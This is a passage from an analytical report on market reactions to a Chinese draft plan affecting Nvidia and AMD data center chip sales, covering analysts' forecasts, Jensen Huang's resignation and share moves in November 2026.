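No analyst is known to have cut a revenue forecast for Nvidia or AMD because of the draft plan. The most likely reason is that their forecasts already included little revenue from data center chip sales in China. Analysts usually start from a company's guidance. Nvidia's guidance already excluded those sales, and AMD's last forecast of MI308 sales in China was tiny.

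Analysts' forecasts probably included little revenue from China. Before Nvidia's November results, analysts expected revenue of $109.1 billion on average, according to Wheatley, 1% more than the company's own forecast of $108 billion, which excluded China. Published averages give only totals, so they don't show directly what each analyst assumed about China. These figures are also from the autumn, and some analysts may have expected more from China in June.

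AMD's case is less clear, because analysts presumably kept its Chinese sales of PC and server processors in their models.

Other commentary in June treated Nvidia's retreat from China as well under way. On 25 June, Deng attributed it to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported on 29 June that Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in their home market. Jefferies gave an estimate for a policy change in November, but it was for the US rule on data centers abroad, not China's plan.

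### Larger moves in November

Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading on 12 November, after Huang resigned. The company was on course to lose about $500 billion in market value, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). It had lost about $11 billion on 9 June. The November drop was also roughly six times Nvidia's typical daily error in the June estimate, so here the link to the news is hard to doubt.

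Concerns about China may still have contributed to that fall. According to the same article, Huang's departure could affect US export policy because of his ties to President Trump and his efforts to keep access to the Chinese market. But Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, thought the main risk was running Nvidia's complicated supply system without him.

Nvidia's shares kept falling and closed at $156.00 on 16 November, down 4.2% that day, according to Upstox's *NVIDIA Corporation Share Price* (2026). The US government filed its rule on data centers abroad on the same date, which may have added to the losses. By then the shares were 25% below their price on the eve of the Bloomberg report, but the plan did not cause the whole decline, because about half of it came in one morning for a different reason.

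The next day Nvidia published its results, and its shares rose more than 4% in late trading, even though the company said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and forecast no data center chip revenue from there. The rise doesn't prove that investors thought the halt cost nothing, because they received good news at the same time. The lost sales were small by comparison. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, which beat analysts' average forecast by $4.9 billion. That gap was about twice Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter just ended.

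AMD's shares also rose after it reported results on the evening of 3 November. They gained more than 9% at one point and were still up more than 7% when 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026) appeared. AMD forecast revenue about $770 million above analysts' expectations, again roughly twice the highest quarterly MI308 sales to China it has disclosed. Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne said the results would encourage investors who had begun to question the returns on AI spending.

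Those doubts had already hurt AMD's shares in October. They fell 18% that month, after gaining 29% in September, according to Upstox's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. Share Price* (2026). They ended October at $504.12, about 3% above their price on the day before Bloomberg published its report.
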